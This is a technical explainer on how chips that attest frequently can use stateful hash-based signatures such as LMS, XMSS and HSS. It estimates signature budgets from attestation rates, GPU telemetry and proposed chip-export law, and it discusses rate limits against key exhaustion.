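# Signature budgets and state management when chips sign frequent attestations with hash-based signatures

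## What a chip signs, and how hash-based signatures work

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed statement about itself, called an attestation, to another party, the verifier, who checks it before trusting the machine. An attestation can cover the chip's identity, the firmware it runs, its configuration or the amount of work it has done. Data centre operators use attestations to catch counterfeit parts and machines with bad firmware. Cloud customers use them to check hardware they rent but will never see.

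Chips today mostly sign with elliptic curves, and anyone with a large enough quantum computer could forge those signatures. Hash-based signatures would remain secure, but they are harder to use. Two standard schemes, LMS (Leighton-Micali Signatures) and XMSS (the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme), give each key a fixed number of signatures and require the chip to record which parts of the key it has already used. SLH-DSA, a newer standard, needs no such record, but its signatures are large and slow to make. A common worry is that a chip that attests every few minutes for years will run out of signatures. That is a real risk with small keys, but large keys can outlast the chip. With large keys, the hard part is protecting the record of what the chip has used, which is a less obvious problem and probably a more serious one.

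### One attestation, from request to verdict

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a device that has its own key pair and a certificate from its vendor. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which compares the claims with a policy. How far the signature can be trusted depends on the details, so this section follows one example, a GPU in a rented server.

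The verifier first generates a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and sends it to the server. The chip includes the nonce in the data it signs, so the verifier can be sure that the chip signed after the request went out. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good attestation and send the recording after replacing the firmware.

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum described the rest of the route for the company's Hopper GPUs in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The request passes through management software to the driver, which fetches signed measurements from a small processor on the GPU. The driver fetches them over SPDM, the industry protocol that accelerators and other devices use to authenticate and report measurements.

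A measurement is usually a hash of some piece of firmware. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Changing one bit of the firmware gives a completely different hash. The part of the chip that measures and signs must be isolated from the code it measures; otherwise, tampered code could sign a false report about itself. This isolation is a basic assumption of *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the 2023 document in which the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defined the field's vocabulary.

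The processor signs the nonce and the measurements together, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The verifier has probably never dealt with this chip, so the signature alone proves little. A chain of certificates connects it to a known manufacturer, and each certificate is a signed statement that the next key in the chain is genuine. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the chain for the BlueField-3 network processor. The device's firmware image contains the top three certificates, and the factory writes a fourth into protected memory during production. The chip generates the rest each time it boots and holds them in volatile memory. It signs with the private key that corresponds to the last certificate.

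To check the bundle, the verifier follows the certificate chain up to a root certificate it already trusts and looks up whether any certificate along the way is revoked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the possible results as valid, expired, invalid and revoked. The verifier also checks the signature against the chip's public key and compares the nonce with the one it sent. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a wrong nonce and a broken chain as separate errors. This distinction is useful because a wrong nonce may be a temporary glitch that goes away on a retry, while a broken chain puts the chip's identity in doubt. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes the vendor publishes for good firmware.

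Once the verifier reaches a verdict, somebody has to act on it. The Trusted Computing Group says a verifier that writes its results to a log nobody reads does nothing for security. The verifier must be able to grant or withhold some privilege, such as access to a customer's data.

This exchange relies on several signatures, which are made at different rates. The manufacturer signs its part of the certificate chain once per chip. The vendor signs reference values when it releases firmware. A chip that makes its own certificates at boot adds a few signatures per restart. But the chip's attestation key signs every time the chip attests, so frequent attestation could exhaust that key's limited supply of signatures.

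Chips attest often because even a perfect verdict goes out of date. The nonce shows when the signature was made, but not how old the measurements are. The IETF gives the example of a device that records values at boot, stores them, and signs them much later, when it finally has a network connection. The chip's state can also change a moment after it signs. The usual remedy is to check again, and according to the Trusted Computing Group, customers have come to expect continuous proof.

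### On request or on schedule

In the exchange above the chip attests only when someone asks. A heartbeat is an attestation or usage report that the chip sends on a fixed schedule, so that a missing one is itself informative. (SPDM has a message with the name HEARTBEAT, which is something else: it carries no signature and only keeps a session alive.)

*Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes challenge and response along with two models that suit heartbeats better. In the uni-directional model, the chip sends evidence without waiting for a request. In the streaming model, the verifier subscribes and receives evidence until the subscription ends.

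A heartbeat needs proof of freshness other than a nonce, since no verifier has just sent one. A chip with a reliable clock could sign a timestamp, but chips often lack one. The IETF notes that in many protected execution environments the only clock sits outside the protected part. A chip can instead use an epoch ID, a value that a trusted distributor broadcasts at intervals and that every chip copies into its next report. One epoch ID can serve a whole fleet. However, an attacker who delays the broadcast can trick a verifier into accepting evidence from a past epoch as fresh, even though an attack has since compromised the chip.

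Heartbeats can reveal changes that an attestation on request may miss, because an attestation on request describes the chip at about one moment. In the uni-directional model, Birkholz and colleagues allow a chip to send only what has changed since its last report, but they require it to include every change it detected, even one that has since been reversed. If someone switched a setting off at noon and back on at one o'clock, the report should therefore show both changes.

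If a chip attests on a schedule, its designer can calculate in advance how many signatures it will need. If it attests on request, the number depends on how often others ask, including attackers, unless the chip limits requests.

### Why today's signatures have to go

An RSA key is safe as long as nobody can factor a very large number. An elliptic-curve key is safe as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means working out how many times a known point on the curve must be added to itself to reach the point in the public key. Both problems reduce to finding the period of a repeating function, which a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could do quickly. Its owner could then take the public key from a chip's certificate, compute the private key and sign anything. In *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, published by the US standards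 agency NIST, Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020) therefore expect such a computer to break every scheme in FIPS 186, the US standard for conventional signatures. Hash functions have no such period to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's search algorithm, which reduces the work of inverting a 256-bit hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, still far too many to be feasible.

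### A key that signs one message

The signer picks a random secret x and hashes it repeatedly to get a chain of values H(x), H²(x), H³(x), and so on. Anyone who holds one value in the chain can compute all the later ones but not the earlier ones. LMS and XMSS use slightly different versions of the Winternitz scheme, which builds signatures from this property.

Suppose the message hashes to two base-4 digits, each 0, 1, 2 or 3. The signer draws a secret for each digit, x₀ and x₁, and hashes each secret three times to form a chain. The ends of the chains, H³(x₀) and H³(x₁), go into the public key. To sign a digit d, the signer releases the value d steps along its chain. For the digits 1 and 2, these values are H(x₀) and H²(x₁). The verifier hashes H(x₀) twice more and H²(x₁) once more, then checks that the results match the public key.

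This scheme is not yet secure. An attacker who sees H(x₀) can hash it once to get a valid signature for the digit 2, or twice to get one for the digit 3. The attacker can raise digits this way but not lower them.

The repair is a checksum that falls when the digits rise. For each digit, take its distance from 3, and add these up. The digits 1 and 2 give (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 3. The checksum can be as high as 6, for the digits 0 and 0, so it needs two base-4 digits of its own, and 3 becomes 0 and 3. The signer sets up two more chains, from secrets x₂ and x₃, and signs these digits too:

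| | First message digit | Second message digit | Checksum, high digit | Checksum, low digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit to sign | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Value in the signature | H(x₀) | H²(x₁) | x₂ | H³(x₃) |
| Hashes left for the verifier | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker now wants to change the digits 1 and 2 to 3 and 2. They can produce the message part by hashing H(x₀) twice. But the checksum of 3 and 2 is 0 + 1 = 1, with the digits 0 and 1, so the attacker needs H(x₃) and has only H³(x₃), which is two steps too far along the chain. Every other change would also require running at least one chain backwards, because raising a message digit lowers the checksum, and a smaller number always has at least one smaller digit.

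Cooper and colleagues work through a larger example with a 32-bit digest in base 16. The eight hexadecimal digits 6, 3, F, 1, E, 9, 0 and B have a checksum of 61, or 3D in hexadecimal. With one chain per digit, including the two checksum digits, the signature needs ten chains. A real SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal digits and a three-digit checksum, so it needs 67 chains. At 32 bytes per chain, the one-time signature takes 2,144 bytes. By comparison, the elliptic-curve signature on an NVIDIA certificate shown on the IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* takes 104 bytes.

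Computing the public key means walking all 67 chains to the end, 15 steps each, or 1,005 hashes. Signer and verifier later split that same walk between them, so each does about 500 on average. A designer can shift the balance between size and work. In base 256 only 34 chains are necessary and the signature shrinks to 1,088 bytes, but each chain is now 255 steps long and the full walk takes 8,670 hashes. In other words, half the size costs more than eight times the work. (Anyone reading the standards should watch the letter w. In LMS it stands for the bits per digit and in XMSS for the base, so w = 4 in LMS corresponds to w = 16 in XMSS.)

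In practice, LMS also puts a different prefix in front of the input to every hash. The prefix contains the number of the one-time key, the digit and the position in the chain. XMSS does much the same, with some extra masking. This prevents an attacker from testing one guess against millions of values at once.

A Winternitz key is a one-time key, meaning it can safely sign only one message. Signatures on two different messages reveal enough points on the hash chains for an attacker to forge signatures on other messages.

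### Many one-time keys under one root

A key that can sign only once is of little use to a chip that attests all day. The manufacturer could give the chip a million one-time keys and certify the whole list, but even at 32 bytes each, the list would be 32 megabytes, and every verifier would need a copy. With a Merkle tree, the manufacturer can certify a single hash instead of the list.

With eight one-time public keys, k0 to k7, hashing each key gives the leaves, h0 to h7. Hashing the leaves together in pairs gives h01, h23, h45 and h67. Hashing these in pairs gives h0–3 and h4–7, and hashing those two together gives the root, h0–7. The root is the long-term public key and the only part the manufacturer has to certify.

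```
                        h0–7   root = public key
               /                       \
            h0–3                     [h4–7]
          /      \                  /      \
      [h01]      h23             h45        h67
      /   \     /   \           /   \      /   \
     h0   h1  h2   [h3]        h4   h5    h6   h7
```

Suppose the chip signs with k2. The verifier has only the root and must check that k2 belongs to the tree. Along with the Winternitz signature, the chip therefore sends the three hashes in square brackets, h3, h01 and h4–7, which form the authentication path. The verifier finishes the Winternitz chains to get k2, then hashes k2 to get h2. Hashing h2 with h3 gives h23, hashing h01 with h23 gives h0–3, and hashing h0–3 with h4–7 gives a candidate for the root. If the candidate equals the certified root, the signature is valid. To substitute a different key, an attacker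 would have to find some other input that hashes to the same values on the way up.

At each step, the verifier has to know whether the next hash from the path goes on the left or the right, which depends on the key's position in the tree. For example, position 2 is 010 in binary. Reading from the right, one bit per step, a 0 puts the path's hash on the right and a 1 puts it on the left. So every LMS or XMSS signature has to include the position of its one-time key, called the index, and anyone who sees the signature can read it.

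A taller tree makes each signature only slightly larger. Doubling the number of one-time keys adds one level to the tree and one 32-byte hash to the path. A tree with 20 levels above its leaves holds 2²⁰ keys, a little over a million, and its path takes 640 bytes. Adding a base-16 Winternitz signature brings the total to 2,784 bytes, plus a few dozen for the index and other fields.

Creating the key takes more work as the number of leaves grows, because computing the root requires computing every leaf first. At 1,005 hashes per leaf, a million leaves take more than a billion hashes. On a small chip that needs many signatures, this work becomes a problem well before signature size does.

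### Trees that sign the roots of other trees

The solution is to build the large tree in pieces. In a two-layer scheme, the one-time keys of the top tree sign only the roots of bottom trees, and the one-time keys of the bottom trees sign the messages. The verifier still holds only the top tree's root. The layered form of LMS is called HSS (Hierarchical Signature System) and allows up to eight layers. The layered form of XMSS is called XMSS^MT, for "multi-tree", and allows up to twelve.

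Cooper and colleagues draw a small version, with four keys in the top tree and four bottom trees of four keys each, enough for sixteen messages. If the message keys are numbered from 0 to 15, key 6 is in bottom tree 1. When the chip signs with key 6, the signature must contain two one-time signatures, one on the message by key 6 and one on the root of bottom tree 1 by key 1 of the top tree. Each one-time signature comes with its own authentication path.

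In a larger version with two layers of ten levels each, the top tree has 1,024 keys, and each can certify a bottom tree of 1,024 more, so the total is again about a million signatures. The chip initially has to build only the top tree and one bottom tree. Together they have 2,048 leaves and take about two million hashes, roughly five hundred times less work than a single tree with the same capacity. The chip builds each further bottom tree when the previous one is nearly used up. Every attestation must carry a second Winternitz signature, which brings the total to 4,928 bytes and makes verification slower. Signing takes barely any longer, since the chip can compute the signature on a bottom tree's root once and attach it to all 1,024 messages signed with that tree.

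Layers also let a manufacturer spread one key over several hardware modules. One module holds the top tree, the others generate their own bottom trees, and the top module signs the roots of those trees. Cooper and colleagues recommend this to protect against losing the private key along with the device that holds it.

### The record that the chip must keep

A chip can safely keep signing with an elliptic-curve key after losing power, even if it has no record of its earlier signatures. With LMS or XMSS, it can't safely continue without that record, because it needs it to determine which one-time key to use next.

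That record is the state. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), the internet standards body's guidance on the subject, distinguishes it from the private key. The private key is a fixed secret, typically a short seed from which the chip derives each one-time key on demand. The state is usually a counter in the chip's memory that holds the number of the next unused one-time key, and it must change with every signature. People often call this counter the index too, so it is easily confused with the index in a signature, which is public and never changes.

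The chip starts every signing operation by reading its state, a counter. If the counter is 2, the chip writes 3 to non-volatile memory before it derives one-time key 2 from the seed and signs. It then sends the signature with the index 2 and the authentication path. A layered scheme can still use a single counter, because the message key's number also determines which key of the top tree is in use (in the sixteen-message example, key 6 means bottom tree 1). But each key on every layer must sign only one message, and a top key that signed two different roots would be as dangerous as a bottom key that signed two different messages. The verifier needs no counter, but it has to trust that the signer managed its own.

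The standards bodies did not design these schemes for frequent attestation. Cooper and colleagues' main example is firmware updates, where a vendor occasionally signs a release in a highly controlled environment and devices in the field only verify it. In attestation, the chip in the field does the signing. It may lose power at any moment, and it may sign thousands of times between firmware releases. Wiggers and colleagues advise most applications against stateful schemes, particularly applications that might produce an unrestricted number of signatures. They reserve these schemes for cases where the alternatives are too big or too slow and the signing environment is very tightly controlled. However, Cooper and colleagues require all signing to take place inside a hardware module that never exports its secrets, and a chip with a built-in attestation key is arguably closer to that than most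 servers are.

### Two ways to do without the record

SLH-DSA is also hash-based, but it doesn't require the chip to keep a counter. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) gives each key pair between 2⁶³ and 2⁶⁸ smaller keys, depending on the variant, all of which the chip derives from a single seed. The chip uses a randomised hash of the message to pick one. It will rarely pick the same key twice, and an occasional repeat does no harm because these are few-time keys, each safe for a small number of messages. The chip then proves that the chosen key belongs to its public key using a tree of trees with 7 to 22 layers, much like the one in XMSS^MT. Every layer adds another one-time signature, which is why SLH-DSA signatures are so large and take so long to make.

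ML-DSA, which NIST standardised as FIPS 204 in the same year, uses no hash trees and also needs no state. Its security rests on a lattice problem. Roughly, an attacker would have to recover a secret list of small numbers from linear equations with small errors added. Its signatures are smaller than those of SLH-DSA, which will be reason enough for many designers to choose it. However, it requires an extra security assumption. Every practical signature scheme already depends on a hash function to hash its messages, and a hash-based scheme depends on nothing more, whereas ML-DSA would also fail if somebody found a good way to solve those equations.

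### Three numbers for comparing schemes

The choice among these schemes for a given chip depends largely on three quantities. The first is signatures per lifetime, or the signature budget, which is the number of signatures a key can safely make before the chip has to stop signing or get a new key. A single tree with h levels above its leaves has a budget of 2ʰ. The same formula applies to a layered scheme, with h as the total number of levels across all layers.

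Signature size is another consideration. With SHA-256 and base-16 chains, a scheme with L layers and h levels in total needs about 32 × (67L + h) bytes per signature, so an extra layer adds about 2,144 bytes and an extra level adds about 32.

The last is time per signature, which for hash-based schemes depends mostly on how many hashes the chip computes. The one-time signature takes about 500 hashes. The authentication path can take far more, because a chip that stored none of its tree would have to rebuild all of it for each attestation. Implementations therefore keep part of the tree in memory, and signing speed depends heavily on how much memory the chip can spare for this.

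## Estimating how many signatures a chip will make

To judge whether a key's signature budget is large enough, a designer needs an estimate of demand: the number of signatures the chip will make with that key before it retires. The estimate has the form

N = r × T + Q + M

where r is the rate of scheduled signatures, T is the chip's service life, Q is the number of signatures that other parties trigger, and M is a safety margin. The first term is simple arithmetic. For a service life of five years it gives:

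| Interval between signatures | Signatures in five years | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,826 | 10.8 |
| One hour | 43,830 | 15.4 |
| Five minutes | 525,960 | 19.0 |
| One minute | 2.63 million | 21.3 |
| 30 seconds | 5.26 million | 22.3 |
| One second | 158 million | 27.2 |

A tree with h levels has a budget of 2ʰ signatures, so rounding the last column up gives the number of levels that the schedule alone needs. Attesting every five minutes takes slightly more than 2¹⁹ signatures, so a key with exactly 2¹⁹ would run out about six days early.

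The rate matters much more than the service life. Keeping the chip for ten years instead of five adds one to the last column, while going from hourly to every minute adds almost six. Fleet size doesn't matter at all, because each chip has its own key. A hundred thousand GPUs that attest daily make about 183 million signatures in five years, but each key makes only 1,826 of them. (If the protocol needs two signatures per attestation, r doubles.)

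### What NVIDIA's GPUs sign now

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centre GPUs, shows how easy it is to get r wrong. According to NVIDIA, a host agent on the server collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service. These integrity checks run daily or on demand. GPUs sign them with conventional keys today, but a future GPU that signed daily with a stateful key would need fewer than 2,000 signatures in five years.

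The same agent also sends other data much more often. NVIDIA's *Configuration* page for the agent lists the intervals:

| Task | Default interval | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes or more |
| Inventory | 1 hour | 5 minutes or more |
| Health checks | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Export of health data | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |

Using the one-minute export interval as the signing rate would overestimate demand by a factor of 1,440. The agent collects and sends the health data, and NVIDIA doesn't mention the chip signing it. The service monitors Hopper GPUs as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it offers attestation only on the newer two, so its telemetry evidently doesn't depend on attestation.

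That is fine for an operator who wants to find overheating GPUs. It is less useful to a verifier who distrusts the operator, because whoever controls the server can tamper with the agent or with what it sends. Such a verifier might want the chip itself to sign the telemetry. Over five years, signing every export would take 2.63 million signatures at the default interval and 158 million at the shortest permitted interval. Running the attestation loop as fast as the agent allows would take about 526,000 over the same five years.

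Distrustful verifiers now exist. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (young cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The tool judges a chip's location from server telemetry and message delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Neither method obviously needs extra signatures from the chip, so the requirement may leave r at one per day.

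### What the Chip Security Act would require

A law could make chips sign more often. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to provide a way to detect whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists periodic location checks through a server among the mechanisms the Act might involve. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026 (CBO, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42–0 according to the think tank American Compass.

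Supporters have since tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July the Senate's package of amendments was set to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act, and that Congress might release the defence bill's text within days. As of 4 December, the Act was close to passing but was not yet law.

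The versions published so far set no frequency. Congressman Huizenga offered the most detailed one, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill in June. It allows periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations, location checks by ping, and any other mechanism that the Commerce Department finds convincing. It doesn't define "periodic" or set an interval for the pings.

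In Huizenga's text, an "attestation" is a trusted company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not a signature made by a chip. An exporter could comply through audits or company statements alone, without adding to any chip's signature count.

The ping option is most likely to involve the chip. It would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. If that means one signature per restart, a GPU that restarts daily would sign 1,826 times in five years, and one that restarts monthly would sign 60 times. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the Act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately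 that the company could implement them. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a GPU to have a licence, checked before it could connect, which might add a signature per connection.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because predictable ones give smugglers the chance to move chips beforehand. The same argument applies to signed location checks, but randomizing them would barely change the signature budget. If a verifier requested checks at random times, averaging one an hour, the five-year total would typically be within a few hundred signatures of 43,830.

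If the Act passes in something like Huizenga's form, the Commerce Department could set a signing rate. It would have 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them, and its requirements could vary by region and company. It would also have to reassess the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more, and could demand stronger ones afterwards. A chip's signing rate could therefore change after it ships, perhaps more than once. A designer who can't enlarge the key later should size it for the strictest rule that seems plausible.

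The amendment also says it does not direct the department to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware. A stateful key needs protected non-volatile memory for its counter, so the law probably won't lead chipmakers to add this memory to chips that lack it.

### Pings, usage reports and workload certificates

Where a proposal gives no rate, the designer has to derive one from the purpose of the report.

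Location checks are meant to detect when a chip has been moved. The time a chip takes to answer a server's ping limits how far away it can be, because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. One server can establish only a maximum distance, so a precise check needs several. If the chip signs a separate reply to each of four servers, an hourly check takes about 175,000 signatures in five years. Hourly checks may be excessive, since moving a rack of GPUs to another country takes days and such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported by Voltgrid News. A daily check with four servers would catch most moves and take 7,305 signatures over the same period.

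In usage metering, the chip reports how much work it has done, for example so that a regulator can detect a large undeclared training run. There is no standard reporting interval. The interval depends mainly on how quickly the verifier needs to notice a missing report. If a training run of concern takes weeks, hourly reports look more than adequate, and reporting every second would be hard to justify.

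Workload certificates, which are signed statements about particular jobs, have no standard rate either. The count depends on the number of jobs and what qualifies as one, rather than on a signing interval. A GPU that spends a month on one training run might sign a single certificate for it. If a GPU answers ten chatbot requests per second and signs a certificate for each, it makes about 1.6 billion signatures in five years, ten times the largest number in the table above. If a proposal for workload certificates doesn't define "workload", its signature budget is therefore uncertain by a factor of many millions.

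### Signatures that other parties trigger

The term Q covers attestations on request, and it is the hardest to estimate because the chip's designer doesn't control how many are requested. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence to owners, operators and cloud tenants, so several parties may want to check the same GPU. Each verifier sends its own nonce, so each needs a separate signature.

Signatures accumulate slowly in ordinary use. If a cloud company attests a GPU whenever a customer's job starts, and 20 jobs start per day, the GPU will make 36,525 signatures in five years, slightly fewer than an hourly heartbeat would require.

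The chip can't distinguish ordinary use from abuse. Requests reach a GPU through software on the server, and unless something restricts access, any process that can communicate with the driver can request a signature. That process might be a monitoring script with a bug that makes it retry forever, or malware meant to disable the chip's attestation key. The five-minute minimum in NVIDIA's agent restricts only that agent. Another program could presumably use the same open-source attestation toolkit to request signatures without any such limit.

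If the chip can make ten signatures per second and answers every request, an attacker could use up a key with 2²⁰ signatures in 29 hours. The hourly schedule would use less than 5% of those signatures in five years. So a claim that a key will last for the life of the chip means little unless it specifies who may request signatures.

When a chip signs on request, only its signing speed limits the demand on its key. At 100 signatures per second, non-stop for five years, a chip would make 15.8 billion signatures, or just under 2³⁴. A key with a larger budget can't run out in that time, however many requests arrive. Some layered schemes have budgets this large, as the next section explains. With a smaller budget, the chip has to refuse some requests.

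### Rate limits

A common kind of rate limit gives the chip an allowance that grows by one signature every five minutes, up to a maximum of, say, twelve. Each request uses one signature, and the chip refuses requests when the allowance is empty. Twelve verifiers can then request signatures at once, but the five-year total can't exceed 525,960 plus the initial twelve. The limit has to be enforced in the isolated part of the chip that holds the key, because an attacker who controls the server can remove it from the driver or the agent.

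Many chips have no protected clock that runs while the power is off, so they can measure only the time since they started. If such a chip resets its allowance to twelve at every restart, an attacker who restarts it every two minutes gets 8,640 signatures a day, thirty times the intended 288. To prevent this, the chip can store the allowance in non-volatile memory or start each session with none. Starting with none is simpler, but the first verifier after a restart then has to wait five minutes.

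A rate limit also lets an attacker block honest verifiers by using up each signature as soon as it becomes available. Scheduled heartbeats should therefore have a separate allowance that requests can't use. The chip could also give each verifier its own quota, but it would then need to check verifiers' credentials, which takes time and extra code.

A missing heartbeat matters more if it has legal consequences. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden destination. An honest operator whose chip had run out of signatures, or whose heartbeats an attacker had blocked, could have to explain why it appeared to have smuggled the chip.

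### Putting the estimate together

With a rate limit in place, Q should be the largest number of requests the limit permits, even if the designer expects fewer. For example, suppose a GPU sends an hourly heartbeat and one location report per daily restart, and answers at most one request every five minutes. Over five years, the heartbeats and location reports use 45,656 signatures and the requests use up to 525,960, for a total of about 572,000. If Q were instead based on the 20 jobs per day from the earlier example, the total would be only 82,000. There is little reason to risk using the lower figure, because a budget seven times larger needs fewer than three extra tree levels, which add less than 100 bytes to each signature.

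The margin M covers what the other terms miss, including factory tests, a longer service life and failed attempts. NVIDIA's agent, for example, retries a failed export up to three times by default. Resending the same evidence uses no new signature, but a retry with a new nonce uses one. Power failures can use up more. Some designs save the counter only once per hundred signatures and skip ahead after an interruption so that they never reuse a key. With a daily power loss, such a chip could discard about 180,000 one-time keys in five years, four times as many as an hourly heartbeat uses. If no loss that large is expected, doubling the estimate seems reasonable. Doubling adds one level to the tree and raises the total from 572,000 to about 1.14 million, slightly more than 2²⁰.

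The estimate may still be wrong, so the operator needs a warning before the key runs out. A threshold in days is more useful than a percentage. A key that can make 2²⁰ signatures lasts 728 days at one per minute. If replacing the key takes 90 days, the warning has to come when 129,600 signatures remain. But an attacker who triggers ten signatures per second would use those up in under four hours, so the operator also needs an alarm for an unusually high rate.

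A verifier can track a chip's signing rate without extra messages, because every LMS or XMSS signature includes its index. If a chip attests hourly and no one else requests signatures, the index should rise by 24 a day. A jump of 5,000 overnight means the chip has signed for somebody else or skipped keys, and the operator should find out why.

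## Choosing a stateful key that will last

NIST's SP 800-208 (Cooper et al.) approves only certain tree heights, so a designer can't simply round an estimated signature count up to the next power of two. An LMS tree can have 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 levels, and an XMSS tree can have 10, 16 or 20. The GPU in the last example needs about 1.14 million signatures, 9% more than a tree with 20 levels can make. The next size up in LMS is 25 levels, but XMSS has no larger single tree.

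Layered keys can make many more signatures than single-tree keys. HSS allows any of the five LMS heights on each layer, so a key with two layers of height 15 can make 2³⁰ signatures. XMSS^MT has a fixed total height of 20, 40 or 60, split evenly among its layers.

| Total levels | Signatures | Available in | Lifetime at one a minute | Lifetime at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | LMS | 32 minutes | 32 seconds |
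| 10 | 1,024 | LMS, XMSS, HSS | 17 hours | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 32,768 | LMS, HSS | 23 days | 9 hours |
| 16 | 65,536 | XMSS | 46 days | 18 hours |
| 20 | 1.05 million | LMS, XMSS, HSS, XMSS^MT | 2 years | 12 days |
| 25 | 33.6 million | LMS, HSS | 64 years | 388 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | HSS | 2,041 years | 34 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | HSS, XMSS^MT | 2 million years | 35,000 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | HSS, XMSS^MT | 2 trillion years | 37 billion years |

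A single tree with 20 levels or fewer could run out of signatures during the chip's life. A tree with 25 levels will outlast any chip at one signature a minute, but at one a second it lasts only about a year, so the designer needs several layers of trees.

A layered key can also remove the need for a rate limit. At a continuous 100 signatures a second, an HSS key with 35 levels would last almost 11 years, and an XMSS^MT key with 40 levels would last 348 years.

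### Signature sizes

An LMS signature contains 12 bytes for the index and two codes that identify the settings. The rest consists of hash-sized values: a random value that the chip mixes into the message hash, one value for each Winternitz chain, and one for each level of the authentication path. With n-byte hashes, p chains and h levels, the size in bytes is

12 + n × (1 + p + h)

With 32-byte hashes and w = 8, which means base 256 in LMS, there are 34 chains. A signature then takes 12 + 32 × 55 = 1,772 bytes with a 20-level tree and 1,932 bytes with a 25-level tree. The larger tree adds 160 bytes to each signature and allows 32 times as many signatures. In base 16 there are 67 chains, and signatures from the same trees take 2,828 and 2,988 bytes.

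The chip can also cut each SHA-256 output to 24 bytes, which reduces the base-256 signatures to 1,140 and 1,260 bytes. However, a signer could then find two messages with the same shortened hash in about 2⁹⁶ attempts, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for 32-byte hashes, sign one and later claim to have signed the other. NIST points out that only the signer could do this. In attestation the signer is the chip, which picks the random value itself, so an operator who wanted to rewrite an old usage report would first have to take over the isolated part of the chip.

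XMSS always uses base 16. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) gives signature lengths of 2.44, 2.63 and 2.75 kilobytes for its three heights, about the same as LMS in base 16. The layered XMSS^MT signatures are much larger. These are the sizes with 32-byte hashes:

| Levels / layers | Signature (bytes) | Leaves to build before the first signature |
|---|---|---|
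| 20 / 2 | 4,963 | 2,048 |
| 20 / 4 | 9,251 | 128 |
| 40 / 2 | 5,605 | 2.1 million |
| 40 / 4 | 9,893 | 4,096 |
| 40 / 8 | 18,469 | 256 |
| 60 / 3 | 8,392 | 3.1 million |
| 60 / 6 | 14,824 | 6,144 |
| 60 / 12 | 27,688 | 384 |

The 40/4 set is probably the most practical of these for a chip, but HSS signatures are 40% smaller with the same layout. With four layers of ten levels in base 256, an HSS signature is 5,980 bytes.

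### Why tall trees are slow to create

The chip has to compute every leaf before it can compute the root, and each leaf takes roughly 1,005 hashes in base 16 or 8,670 in base 256. A tree with 25 levels in base 256 therefore takes 2²⁵ × 8,670, or about 291 billion hashes.

Campos, Kohlstadt and colleagues (2020), in *LMS vs XMSS*, measured how long key creation takes on an STM32F4 Discovery board, which has a small 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 processor. With SHA-256 and a ten-level tree, creating an LMS key took 3.8 billion clock cycles in base 16 and 30.1 billion in base 256. At the board's top speed of 168 MHz, that is about 22 seconds and three minutes. They also counted 1.11 million hashes in the base-16 case, 7% more than 1,024 × 1,005, because the chip also has to derive the secrets and join the leaves into a tree.

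An XMSS key with ten levels took 23.6 billion cycles, six times as many as LMS in the same base. XMSS does extra hashing to compute a new prefix and a new mask for every step of every chain. Campos and colleagues made XMSS three times faster by dropping the masks and simplifying how it compresses one-time public keys, but the result no longer follows the standard. LMS in base 256 takes only about a quarter more work than standard XMSS and produces a much smaller signature.

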